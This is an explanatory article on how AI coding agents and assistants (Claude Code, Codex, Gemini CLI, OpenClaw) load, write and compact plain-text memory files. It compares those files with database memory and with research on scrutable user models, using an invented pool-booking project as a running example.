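# Plain-Text Memory Files That Both People and AI Agents Can Read and Edit

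## What memory files are and why agents use them

A memory file is a plain-text file that an AI agent reads in later sessions to guide its behaviour. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it use tools in a loop, such as opening files and running commands, until it finishes a task. Memory files are most common among coding agents, which work in a software project's folders. The files are usually named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md. The .md ending stands for Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists in plain text. A user can open a memory file in any text editor, change a line or delete the whole file, and the agent can do the same with its tools.

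### Why memory has to sit outside the model

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Training sets its parameters, and conversations do not change them. Any information specific to a user or project therefore has to be in the text sent with each request. That text fills the context window, which AI Hero's glossary for developers defines as everything the model sees on a request. The window has a maximum size, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

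The program that assembles this text is called the harness. The software company Software Mansion uses the term for the layer that handles everything except the model, including managing context and memory, carrying out the model's tool calls and coordinating long tasks. In Anthropic's coding product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. A session is one continuous run of an agent. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without memory, the assistant relearns the folder layout every Monday morning and retries the fix that broke the build on Friday.

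Agents can also lose instructions during long sessions. When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces the earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. Each summary drops details, and Du points out that rare but important ones are the most likely to be lost. In Du's hypothetical example, an agent handles 50 exchanges a day, so a week's history of 350 passes through at least three rounds of summarising. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first round but be gone by the third. Keeping the instruction in a file helps because the harness can reload the original wording. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, while an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may be lost.

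Du writes the role of memory as a loop of reading and writing:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent chooses an action *a* based on the latest input *x*, its current goals *g*, and what the reading step *R* returns from the memory *M*. The writing step *U* then updates the memory based on the action, the environment's response *o* and any reward signal *r*. It may add, merge, correct or delete entries. In the simplest kind of memory file, *M* is the file's text, *R* returns all of it regardless of the input, and *U* is an edit. In a database, *R* is a search whose result depends on *x*. In both cases, one bad entry can distort many steps, because the agent's actions determine what it writes and what it writes shapes its later actions.

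Agents do seem to benefit from some kind of memory. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that depend on one another across sessions, task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers swapped an agent with active memory for one that relied on a long context alone. This result supports giving agents memory, but it doesn't show whether that memory should be stored in files.

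### Instruction files and notes files

Take an invented project, a booking site for a public swimming pool. Two developers, Ruth and Daniel, build it with a coding agent. The project folder contains this AGENTS.md:

```
# Pool booking site
- Install dependencies with `npm install`
- Run `npm test` before every commit
- Store all times in UTC; convert them only for display
- Never change a file in `migrations/` that has already run
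```

Ruth typed the heading and the two commands on the first day. Daniel added the line about UTC after noticing that the agent had saved local times. The agent wrote the last line because Ruth told it to add that rule.

On Ruth's computer, outside the project folder, the agent also keeps a MEMORY.md:

```
- Booking tests fail unless the local database is running (see tests.md)
- Ruth wants prices stored in pence, not pounds (see prices.md)
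- Two lanes close on 12 January; booking must block them (see closures.md)
```

The agent wrote all three lines. It added the second after Ruth corrected its code. It put the wrong date in the third, so Ruth opened the file and changed "21" to "12".

AGENTS.md is an instruction file, meaning a memory file written mainly by people. MEMORY.md, with the topic files it points to, is a notes file, written mainly by the agent. Each file in the example also contains something from the other party. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, as it stood in June 2026, makes the same division. The user writes CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions and rules, and Claude writes the notes, which contain "learnings and patterns". By November 2026 Anthropic was sorting the notes into four kinds: facts about the user, feedback, the state of the project, and references to outside sources such as an issue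 tracker. Claude leaves out whatever it could work out from the code.

When Ruth starts a new session, the harness finds both files and puts their text in the context window with her request, though each product has its own rules about which files load and how much of each. The model can then open tests.md if the task calls for it. Loading the files doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. Anthropic describes both kinds of file as context that Claude tries to follow, and tells users who want to block an action outright to use a hook, which is code that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides.

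Researchers have built similar arrangements for their own agents. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the agent has a folder with one file for events and one for general knowledge, a distinction that goes back to the psychologist Endel Tulving. After each reset, the agent gets the full knowledge file but only a one-line summary of each event. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) describes a system with three layers: source records that only grow, topic documents that the agent writes and rewrites from those records, and a small Core file with a size limit, where the agent puts lasting preferences and often-needed background. The agent chooses the topics and the layout of each document.

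### Database memory

The main alternative is database memory, where the agent or harness queries a vector, graph or relational database for stored records.

A vector store relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, gives default lengths of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers for two of its models. Texts with related meanings get lists that lie close together. The usual measure of closeness for two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

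$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and only the product on top matters. To search, the program turns the query into an embedding, compares it with those in the store and returns the closest few records. If Ruth's agent searched for "how do we save money amounts", a vector store could find the note about pence, even though the two texts share no important words. A plain word search would probably miss it.

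A graph store records things and the relations between them, for instance that a closure affects lane 3 and that lane 3 belongs to the main pool, so a program can follow links from one fact to the next. A relational store keeps records in tables with columns fixed in advance, which suits exact questions such as Du's example of finding all failures involving one service in the last seven days. Du notes that a vector store can find what is most similar but not what caused what, and that structured stores need someone to design the structure first.

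*IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agents that look up information in digital building models, shows how file memory differs in practice by giving the same agent different memory layers and holding everything else constant. With vector or graph memory, the agent has to call a search tool and receives a ranked list of results as text. With file memory, a separate agent reads the earlier sessions one by one and maintains a short memory.md, which the harness then puts directly into the working agent's instructions.

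Neither approach handles changing facts by itself. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) gives the example of a project deadline that moves from 15 March to 20 April. A system that only adds records then holds both dates, and a similarity search may return the old one. Mem0 overwrites a fact when a new one conflicts with it, which loses the evidence for the old one, while Zep marks the old link in its graph as no longer valid and keeps the history. A notes file avoids the duplicate if the agent rewrites the line, but the file format doesn't require the agent to do so.

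A harness can also combine the two approaches by building a search index, with or without embeddings, from a folder of memory files. The files remain the original, so a user can delete the index and the program can rebuild it.

### What git adds

Many people keep memory files under git, the standard program for recording the history of a software project. A commit saves the state of all the project's files at one moment, which the handbook on Git's website compares to taking a picture. The whole history is stored on the user's own disk, so a person can compare today's version of a file with last month's offline. The resulting list of added and removed lines is called a diff. A merge combines changes that people or agents made separately since their copies diverged. According to Beej's guide to git, if one person edits line 20 of a file and another edits line 3490, git combines the edits automatically.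 If both edit line 20, git has no basis for choosing between them, and a person has to resolve the conflict.

### How agents came to use files

The preference for files is much older than agents. In the early 1970s, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie built the Unix operating system at Bell Labs so that programs could use disks, terminals and stored data through the same few operations: open, read, write and close. *From "Everything is a File" to "Files Are All You Need"* (Piskala, 2026) traces this idea through the 2010s, when software teams began to keep server settings and security policies as text under version control, to coding agents. An agent that can list, read, write and search files can manage its memory with the tools it already uses for code. Piskala argues by historical analogy and offers no experimental evidence.

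*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on agent memory, borrowed from operating systems by treating the context window as a computer's main memory and databases as its disk. The model edited a small block of key facts in its own context and called functions to search the rest. At about 70% of the window's capacity, the system warned the model to save what mattered. When the window was full, the system removed roughly half the messages and wrote a new summary, but kept the originals in a database where the model could still find them. On questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4 scored 32.1% with only a lossy summary and 92.5% with MemGPT. This is good evidence for keeping searchable originals, though the test did not compare databases with files.

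GPT-4's context window held about 8,000 tokens at the time. By November 2026, Anthropic listed windows of a million tokens for Claude Code. Larger windows let an agent keep more text available within a session, but the next session still started without it.

*AGENTS.md as an Open Standard* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts that by mid-2025 each major coding tool had its own format for instructions, so a team that used several tools had to maintain several files. AGENTS.md was an attempt to agree on one format. Accounts of its origin differ slightly. OpenAI (2025) describes it as an internal solution for its own agent, Codex, released in August 2025, while the AGENTS.md website credits a joint effort that included Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory. Socket's *AGENTS.md Gains Traction as an Open Format for AI Coding Agents* dates the discussions about a common standard to June and the first support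 from several tools to July.

In December 2025 OpenAI handed the AGENTS.md format to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, and said more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it. That figure does not show how well those projects maintain their files. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) notes that the format has no mandatory sections and no fixed schema.

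Notes that agents write themselves became a standard feature of coding products in 2026. In January, GitHub (2026) described a system that lets its Copilot agents share what they learn. For example, one agent can learn a logging format during code review, and another can later use it to find the right log file. Claude Code added self-written notes in version 2.1.59, and MemoryPlugin's *Claude Code Memory, Explained*, a vendor's guide, dates the feature to early 2026. MemGPT grew into a platform called Letta, which has since replaced the MemGPT-style memory tools in its coding agent with a folder of files tracked in git. According to Letta's current documentation, *MemFS*, all Letta agents now keep their long-term memory this way.

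### The case for files

Advocates say that memory files are readable, editable and portable, and that they need no extra software. Letta calls files "simple, universal primitives" that people and agents can both handle with familiar tools. *Is this machine playing?* predicts that memory which people can inspect and edit will stay valuable even as context windows grow. Piskala adds that an agent working through files leaves diffs and commits that others can check. These reasons are plausible, but most rest on design arguments and experience, and each leaves questions unanswered.

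Legibility is how far a person can find, understand and check what an agent has stored and what it will use. Readability is only part of this, because Ruth can read every line of MEMORY.md and still not know which lines the agent will act on. Letting her edit the file creates a different problem, because the agent may be rewriting it at the same time.

Memory files are portable only between products that support the same conventions. In June 2026 Claude Code still did not read AGENTS.md unless the user linked it to a CLAUDE.md. Version 2.1.277 added direct reading, which Anthropic's documentation covered by November. Claude Code's notes files stay on one machine, so Daniel's agent won't have the note about the pence unless Ruth copies it across or moves it into AGENTS.md.

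The claim about extra software is the most practical one, and it holds best while the collection is small. Piskala concedes that large collections need more indexing than a simple text search provides, and Du calls text in the context window transparent and free of infrastructure but "ruthlessly capacity-limited". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with ordinary text search over what the agent has recorded, and adding a vector or graph store only after measuring searches that fail. It describes a design review where the plan for a new agent included a vector database and a knowledge graph before anyone had run a query.

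## How coding agents load and write their memory files

Coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ in which memory files they load and how much of each. They also differ in when they write notes and whether the user has to approve those notes.

### From disk to model in Claude Code

In Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, a CLAUDE.md file has one of four scopes, depending on where it is stored. In the paths below, `~` is the user's home folder.

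| Scope | File | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md` on Linux; other fixed locations on macOS and Windows | Everyone who uses the machine |
| User | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | One person, in all projects |
| Project | `CLAUDE.md` or `.claude/CLAUDE.md` in the project folder | The whole team, through version control |
| Local | `CLAUDE.local.md` in the project folder | One person, in one project |

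Claude Code loads these files in the order shown in the table, from the broadest scope to the most specific. A developer can tell it to skip particular files, which is useful in a large shared codebase where other teams' instructions would also load. The skip setting doesn't affect the organisation's file, but a developer can still exclude that file by turning off CLAUDE.md loading for a session, so a company can't rely on it to enforce anything.

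Claude Code looks for project and local files in the folder where the user started it and in every folder above that. In Anthropic's example, if a user starts a session in `foo/bar/`, the text of `foo/CLAUDE.md` comes before that of `foo/bar/CLAUDE.md`. Within one folder, `CLAUDE.local.md` follows `CLAUDE.md`.

The harness joins all this text end to end, and no file replaces another. If Ruth's user file specifies tabs and the project file specifies two spaces, the model receives both instructions. An earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation said that loading a user's personal rules first gave the project's rules higher priority. The November edition keeps that order, so the model still reads the project's rules last, but it says that neither set overrides the other and that Claude may follow either.

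A CLAUDE.md file can also import other files. A line such as `@docs/git-instructions.md` makes Claude Code insert that file's text, and imported files can import others, up to four steps deep. Claude Code treats a path in backticks as ordinary text. Imports help people organise a long file, but they save no space in the context window because the imported text loads along with the file that imports it. The first time a project's file imports something from outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user for approval, since a colleague may have added the line.

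To save space, a team can use path-scoped rules. These are Markdown files in the folder `.claude/rules/`, each beginning with a short block of settings that programmers call frontmatter. Daniel could move the rule about database migrations out of the main file and into this one:

```
---
paths:
  - "migrations/**"
---
- Never change a migration that has already run
```

Claude Code would then load the rule only when Claude reads, writes or edits a file in the migrations folder. If Daniel breaks the frontmatter with a typo, Claude Code ignores the settings and loads the rule in every session, which wastes a little space but doesn't lose the instruction. Claude Code also loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder of the working folder only when Claude accesses another file in that subfolder.

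Length limits depend on when a file loads. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md of up to 4 MiB in full and skips anything larger. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines because longer files use more tokens and Claude follows them less reliably, but Claude Code doesn't enforce this. Since version 2.1.309, files that load later in the session have been limited to 40,000 characters for a context window of 200,000 tokens, and to 150,000 or 200,000 characters, depending on the model, for a window of a million tokens. If one of these files is too long, Claude gets only the beginning and an instruction to open the rest.

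The text that reaches the model can also be shorter than the text on disk because Claude Code removes HTML comments, which are passages between `<!--` and `-->` that web browsers don't display. It strips a comment from a CLAUDE.md if the comment stands as a block of its own, so Daniel can explain to Ruth why a rule exists without using any of the context window. It keeps comments inside code blocks. Claude sees every comment if it opens the CLAUDE.md with its ordinary file-reading tool, so comments are not a reliable way to hide something from the agent.

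### When Claude Code reads AGENTS.md

Ruth and Daniel's pool-booking project has an AGENTS.md and no CLAUDE.md. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no project or local CLAUDE file in the working folder or any folder above it. Ruth's user file doesn't affect this check.

A local file does count, so if Ruth creates a CLAUDE.local.md to record which test customers she prefers, Claude Code stops reading AGENTS.md on her computer and her agent no longer gets Daniel's rule about UTC. Daniel doesn't notice, because her local file isn't in the shared repository and his own sessions still load AGENTS.md. Ruth can fix this by setting Claude Code to read both kinds of file. Alternatively, the team can add a CLAUDE.md with the single line `@AGENTS.md`, which also works on versions that can't read AGENTS.md directly.

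### Where the text goes, and what compaction does to it

A request to a language model usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the product's developer, followed by the user's messages. Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. To put an instruction in the system prompt itself, a user has to pass it with a special option when launching the program. Anthropic considers that option better suited to scripts than to everyday work.

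Position in the conversation also affects what survives compaction. The harness restores the project's root CLAUDE.md word for word, but path-scoped rules and CLAUDE.md files from subfolders are part of the message history because they load alongside the files that trigger them. According to Anthropic's guide to the context window, the summary replaces them along with the rest of that history, and they return only when Claude next accesses a matching file. The harness also rereads up to five files that Claude read or edited during the session, starting with the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude gets only its path.

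Path-scoped rules save space but may not survive compaction. If a rule has to survive, Anthropic advises users to move it into the root CLAUDE.md or remove its `paths` setting. The scoped version is probably adequate for Daniel's migration rule, because the rule matters only when Claude is working on a migration, and that work triggers it. A rule such as "ask before deleting customer data" isn't tied to one folder, so it belongs in the root file.

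### Claude Code's notes

Claude Code keeps its notes for each project in `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/`, and derives the project's name from the git repository. All subfolders of the repository share one set of notes, as do separate working copies made with git's worktree feature. MEMORY.md is the index, with one line for each note, and the notes themselves are in topic files. The file prices.md from Ruth's project might look like this:

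```
---
type: feedback
modified: 2026-11-18T09:42:07Z
---
Ruth wants prices stored in pence, not pounds.
```

The `type` field records which of Anthropic's four kinds of note this is. The `modified` field, which requires version 2.1.214 or later, records when Claude last wrote the file. Claude Code updates it only in files that already have frontmatter. The timestamp is a slightly less reliable guide to how current a fact is than Anthropic's description suggests, because Claude can edit a note without rechecking the fact. If Claude corrects a spelling mistake in November in a note last checked in March, the timestamp changes to November.

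At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md or the first 25 KB, whichever limit it reaches first. It loads no topic files. Claude opens those with its ordinary file tools when it judges that it needs them. If lines average *b* bytes and a KB is 1,000 bytes, the number of lines that load is roughly

$$n = \min\left(200,\ \frac{25{,}000}{b}\right)$$

Up to 125 bytes per line, the line limit applies first. With lines of 150 bytes, only about 166 load.

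Each time Claude writes to the MEMORY.md index, the harness measures the file. If it is close to a limit, the harness reminds Claude to shorten it by merging entries or moving detail into topic files. If it is already too long, the harness saves the new text but returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the file. Anthropic describes this check only for Claude's writes, so if Ruth pastes in lines with a text editor, the harness presumably won't check them until Claude next changes the index.

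Claude Code keeps its notes until Claude or the user removes them, but it deletes old session transcripts, by default after 30 days according to *Memory & Context*, a third-party list of its settings. After a month, Ruth may therefore still have a note but not the conversation that would explain it.

Claude Code can start subagents, which are additional agents that each handle part of a task in their own context window. A subagent doesn't receive the main conversation's notes unless it starts as a copy of that conversation, but a user can give it a separate notes folder.

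### A session started in foo/bar

Suppose the pool project's repository is in a folder called `foo`, and Ruth starts Claude Code in its subfolder `bar`. Her company has no organisation-wide file. The team has added a `foo/CLAUDE.md` that imports `AGENTS.md`. The `bar` folder contains Ruth's `CLAUDE.local.md` and its own `CLAUDE.md`, which includes one comment for human readers. The notes folder contains a `MEMORY.md` of 230 lines (about 18 KB).

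By the time the model starts on Ruth's first request, the context window contains:

1. the system prompt
2. her user file, `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`
3. `foo/CLAUDE.md`, with the text of AGENTS.md inserted
4. `foo/bar/CLAUDE.md`, without the comment
5. `foo/bar/CLAUDE.local.md`
6. lines 1 to 200 of MEMORY.md
7. Ruth's request

The instruction files are listed in the order Anthropic specifies. The index also loads at the start, but is listed after them only for convenience. Claude Code adds the names of any connected tools and short descriptions of the available skills, which are stored procedures the agent can open when a task needs them.

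The following text is on Ruth's disk but not in the context window:

- lines 201 to 230 of MEMORY.md
- every topic file, including prices.md
- the comment in `foo/bar/CLAUDE.md`
- `foo/bar/reports/CLAUDE.md`, until Claude touches another file in the reports folder
- the rule in `foo/bar/.claude/rules/migrations.md`, until Claude touches a migration

The last 30 lines of the index are the most serious omission. The topic files they point to still exist, and Claude could find them by listing the folder, but nothing in the context window mentions them. If Claude has been adding new entries at the bottom, it loses its newest notes first. Ruth could open MEMORY.md, see the note about the January lane closures on line 214 and reasonably assume Claude has loaded it.

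In Claude Code, a user can type `/context all` to see which instruction files loaded at the start of the session, listed under "Memory files". A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder won't appear there because it loads later. When it does load, Claude Code prints a line with the file's path.

### How Codex loads AGENTS.md

Codex also reads broad instructions before specific ones, but it selects among files and has a much smaller size limit. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex starts with the user's personal file in `~/.codex`. It then reads at most one instruction file from each folder, from the project's root down to the working folder. AGENTS.override.md takes precedence over an AGENTS.md in the same folder. If neither exists, Codex tries any other filenames that the user has listed in its settings.

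For the pool site, Daniel could put an AGENTS.override.md in a payments folder that already has an AGENTS.md. Codex would leave that folder's AGENTS.md out of the prompt, but it would keep any conflicting instructions from the root and join them to the override, just as Claude Code joins files from different folders. OpenAI writes that files closer to the working folder override earlier guidance because they appear later in the prompt. Anthropic tells its users that the model may follow either of two conflicting instructions, and OpenAI describes no mechanism that would prevent this in Codex.

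By default, Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB. Since it starts at the root and works down, a very long root file can use up the limit before Codex reaches the instructions nearest the work, which are often the most relevant. A user can raise the limit or divide a long file among subfolders, so that each session loads only the parts on its path. Claude Code, by default, loads each file in full up to 4 MiB, which risks filling the context window with text the task doesn't need.

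Codex assembles these instructions once, when a run or interactive session starts. OpenAI recommends restarting Codex if the instructions look out of date.

### Three ways to write notes

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding agent) all write notes files from what happens in a session. They differ in when they write them and in what has to happen before the next session can use a draft.

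| | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex (2026 documentation) | Gemini CLI (2026 documentation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On in local sessions | Off | Off; experimental |
| Where the notes go | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/` | `~/.codex/memories/` | Project memory folder or `~/.gemini/GEMINI.md`, after approval |
| When it writes | During the session | In the background, once a session has been idle | In the background, after three idle hours |
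| Approval before use | No | No | Yes |
| What loads at the start | 200 lines or 25 KB of MEMORY.md | Up to 5,000 tokens of a summary (April 2026) | Approved text only |

Claude Code lets the model decide what to save. Claude saves a fact if it seems likely to be useful in a later conversation, and the harness displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories". If Ruth asks Claude to remember something, it adds the fact to its notes. To change CLAUDE.md, she has to ask explicitly or edit the file herself. *Memory & Context* also lists an option that consolidates existing notes in the background, so notes may also change outside the session.

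Codex does this work outside the session. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the harness waits until a session has been idle for some time, to avoid summarising unfinished work, and skips very short sessions. It can also postpone the job when the user is close to a usage limit. *Memories* doesn't give the length of the wait. Mem0, a company that sells memory software for agents, reports a default of six hours, while design notes from February 2026, preserved in a modified copy of Codex called *Agent IDE*, specify at least twelve. The six-hour figure is more recent, so it is more likely to describe the current product, but it comes from a vendor's blog.

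The design notes describe two phases. In the first, a model reads each eligible session and writes a summary and a set of raw notes. In the second, one consolidation agent merges these into a shared folder. Users can choose a different model for each phase in the settings. According to the design notes, all projects share this folder, whereas Claude Code keeps a separate one for each repository. Ruth's preference for pence would be stored beside notes from unrelated work, so the consolidation agent would have to make clear which project the preference applies to.

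Codex also has a file called MEMORY.md, but uses it differently from Claude Code. *Codex CLI Memory Internals*, an April 2026 blog post based partly on the program's source code, reports that the harness loads a separate file, memory_summary.md, at the start of each session and cuts it off at 5,000 tokens. The agent searches MEMORY.md when it needs more. A person used to Claude Code could easily mistake the contents of Codex's MEMORY.md for text the model sees at the start of each session.

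OpenAI calls the files "generated state". Users can inspect them, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits as the main way to control what Codex remembers. It tells teams to keep mandatory rules in AGENTS.md or in documentation under version control. This advice makes sense because a later consolidation could rewrite a line that Ruth has corrected. She can use a command to set whether the current session may read existing notes and whether Codex may learn from that session. Codex also removes secrets such as passwords from generated notes, though OpenAI still tells users to review the files before sharing them.

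*Memories* describes the feature as off by default and unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland at launch. *Now in Europe*, a June 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, announces its release in those regions, where it is also off by default.

Gemini CLI adds a person to the process. Google's *Auto Memory* describes a background job that runs when a user starts the program. The job looks for earlier sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages. An extraction agent reads the promising ones and drafts proposals. Its instructions are to propose nothing unless the evidence is strong, so many runs produce no drafts.

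The drafts go into a review inbox, which the user opens by typing `/memory inbox`. A proposed change to a memory file takes the form of a patch, a small file listing the lines to add and remove. The central part of a patch for Ruth's preference might be:

```
 - Booking tests fail unless the local database is running
+- Ruth stores prices in pence, not pounds
```

The plus sign marks the new line, and the line above shows where it goes. Ruth can apply the patch or dismiss it. If she applies it, Gemini CLI changes the file and reloads its memory in the current session. Until then, no session loads the draft. The job can propose changes to her private project notes or her personal `~/.gemini/GEMINI.md`, and it can draft new skills. It can't propose changes to the project's shared GEMINI.md, so it doesn't turn one person's habits into instructions for the whole team.

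The editing restriction applies only to Gemini CLI's background job. If Ruth tells the main agent to remember that prices are in pence, the agent can edit the relevant Markdown file directly. Google evidently treats an explicit request as permission to edit, but wants guesses from old transcripts checked first.

The tools differ in how soon a later session can use a correction. Say Ruth corrects the agent about pence at 2:00 p.m. and stops work at 2:30. Claude Code may write the note within moments, and a session she opens at 2:35 can load it. With Codex and a six-hour wait, her session becomes eligible for extraction at 8:30 that evening at the earliest. According to *Codex CLI Memory Internals*, extraction happens at the start of a later session, so the first session next morning may begin before the note is ready. In Gemini CLI, her session becomes eligible at 5:30 if she sent ten messages,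 but she still has to start the program again and approve the note.

A delay helps when the user changes a decision. If Ruth changed her mind about pence at 2:20, a program that reads the whole session afterwards can find both decisions, while one that writes immediately has to correct its earlier note. Approval protects best against a bad inference, but it takes the user's time, and an inbox that nobody opens produces no memory. Claude Code's method is a reasonable default for small facts that are easy to correct. The Gemini CLI arrangement is safer for notes that could lead to lost data.

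### OpenClaw, a personal assistant

OpenClaw is an assistant that people can message through services such as Telegram and Discord, so it has to remember details of a person's life as well as a codebase. It stores its memory files in `~/.openclaw/workspace` by default, according to its *Memory overview*. USER.md contains the person's lasting preferences, written as commands, and MEMORY.md contains other lasting facts and decisions. The agent writes observations into daily notes with names such as `memory/2026-12-05.md`. DREAMS.md summarizes memory changes for people to read, and the harness never loads it into the context window.

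OpenClaw loads USER.md and MEMORY.md at the start of a session, unless its records mark their contents as coming from an untrusted source. Daily notes usually stay on disk until the agent searches for them, but when the user starts a session with `/new` or `/reset`, OpenClaw automatically loads the notes from that day and the day before.

OpenClaw's *System prompt*, an older page from the same documentation, gives default limits of 12,000 characters for each file and 60,000 for all files loaded at the start combined. If a file is too long, the harness shortens the loaded copy and marks the cut, but leaves the original unchanged. OpenClaw puts these files in the system prompt, while Claude Code uses a user message. OpenClaw also refreshes them on each turn, so a long conversation can pick up a change to MEMORY.md without a restart.

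Before compaction, OpenClaw gives the agent a hidden turn to save anything important. In that turn, the agent can only append to the daily note, and the harness rejects text that only repeats what is already there. Claude Code instead rereads files after compaction, which restores instructions already on disk. OpenClaw's extra turn lets the agent save facts that exist only in the conversation, though the model still has to recognise that they matter.

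OpenClaw then uses a scheduled background process called dreaming, which is on by default, to decide which observations to keep in long-term memory. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, ordinary code ranks the candidates by signals such as how often the agent has retrieved a note, for how many different queries, and over how many days. Candidates that pass fixed thresholds go to a model, which merges duplicates and retires outdated entries in MEMORY.md. If the model's version removes too many existing entries or exceeds the size limit, the harness rejects it and tries to append the new entries instead.

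This makes proven use the main test, whereas Claude Code asks the model to predict whether a fact will be useful. OpenClaw's method should keep out many trivial notes, but it is poorly suited to important facts that are rarely needed, such as an allergy that comes up only when the assistant books a restaurant. The user can get around this by asking the assistant to remember such a fact, since an explicit request can also write to USER.md or MEMORY.md.

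When the agent searches its notes, OpenClaw ranks each result by a product of three terms:

$$s = r \cdot 2^{-t/30} \cdot w$$

Here *r* is the note's relevance to the query, *t* is its age in days and *w* depends on an importance rating from 1 to 10. A note's score halves every 30 days, so a 60-day-old note has to be four times as relevant as a new one of equal importance to score the same.

The importance rating sits in an HTML comment at the end of an entry, and another comment can list trigger phrases:

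```
- Store prices in pence. <!-- trigger: prices, invoices --> <!-- importance: 8 -->
```

If an incoming message matches an entry's triggers closely enough, OpenClaw adds the entry to the context for that reply, up to three entries per turn. A comment in OpenClaw's MEMORY.md can therefore determine when the agent sees an entry, and someone who deletes the comment as clutter changes the agent's behaviour. In a CLAUDE.md, by contrast, the harness removes any comment on its own line, so such comments serve only as notes for people.

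OpenClaw can also import notes from Codex and Claude Code, since all three use Markdown. It copies them into a separate folder and makes them searchable, but doesn't merge them into its own MEMORY.md. If Ruth switched to OpenClaw, her note about pence would come with her, but it would no longer load at the start of each session.

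## What a person can learn from a file and from a database

Legibility depends on whether the user can reach what the agent has stored, understand it, know that it is complete, and predict how it will affect the agent's behaviour. Plain files make stored text easy to reach and usually easy to understand, but they help much less with knowing whether it is complete and hardly at all with predicting behaviour. Databases often contain equally readable text, but getting to it and knowing which records a search will return are harder.

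| | Plain files | Vector store | Graph store | Hosted assistant's memory page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can she reach it? | Yes, in any text editor | With a query or a viewer, if she has access | With a query or a viewer, if she has access | Only what the provider displays |
| Can she understand it? | Usually | The text, yes; the embedding, no | Usually, though short facts lose context | Usually |
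| Can she know it is complete? | For one file, yes; for everything the agent may use, no | She can list the records, but the agent may have other sources | As for a vector store | Often not; ChatGPT's summary omits details |
| Can she predict its effect? | Only by testing | Only by testing, and a search may not return the record | Only by testing, and a search may not reach the fact | Only by testing, with some help from lists of sources |

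Hosted assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store their memory of a user on the provider's servers and show some of it on a settings page.

### Scrutable user models

Researchers studied these questions decades ago. They called the information a program holds about a person a user model, and called the model scrutable if the person could examine it to find out why the program behaved as it did. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, describes an imaginary personalised newspaper with a reader called Jane. If it shows her a story about Flipper films, she should be able to find the stored preference behind that choice and the evidence for the preference, such as high ratings she once gave to children's films about animals. Kay's group at the University of Sydney developed a way of storing user models that kept track of such evidence, so that the interface could explain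 both a preference and where it came from.

By that standard, most notes files are only partly scrutable. Ruth can read a line about her preferences, but the line rarely shows whether she asked for it or the agent guessed it from something she did once.

Researchers at the same university tested whether people would use such explanations. Their program, Tutor, adapted its lessons to each student's answers on a profile page. According to *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, 113 students registered for the first version, 29% explored how it adapted the lessons, and 27% of those, about nine people, checked what it had included or left out. Five volunteers later tried a redesigned version, Tutor3. All five understood that the profile controlled the lessons, but three needed help finding the program's explanation of what it had changed on a page, and one couldn't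 work out how to get back to the profile. The researchers concluded that it is "quite difficult to support scrutability".

Five people are too few to estimate rates. Still, Tutor3 was an easy case, with eight profile questions and fixed rules that linked each answer to a passage of text. A coding agent's memory is longer, and no fixed rule connects a line of it to what the model does.

Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) brought the idea closer to memory files in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, often represent each user as an embedding that people can't interpret. The paper proposes using a short description in ordinary language instead. In one illustration, a program works out from someone's ratings that they like science fiction and films about prison. The user removes the part about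 prison, adds detail about the kinds of science fiction they enjoy, and gets different suggestions.

For this to work, the description has to be short enough for a person to review and edit, and the recommendations have to depend on that text alone. An earlier system displayed readable sentences about each user, but its recommendations also relied on numerical weights that the sentences left out, so users couldn't tell from the text what the program was using. Coding agents have a similar problem because they draw on several files, the code and their training as well as their notes.

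There is less evidence that people can steer a program by editing its description of them. Radlinski and colleagues cite early document-filtering systems whose users edited their profiles without getting better results, but the researchers suspect that the keyword format was to blame. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a recommender that works from written profiles and performs about as well as popular systems. The quality of its recommendations depends on how much the profile contains, so keeping the profile short may make them worse.

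### One preference stored three ways

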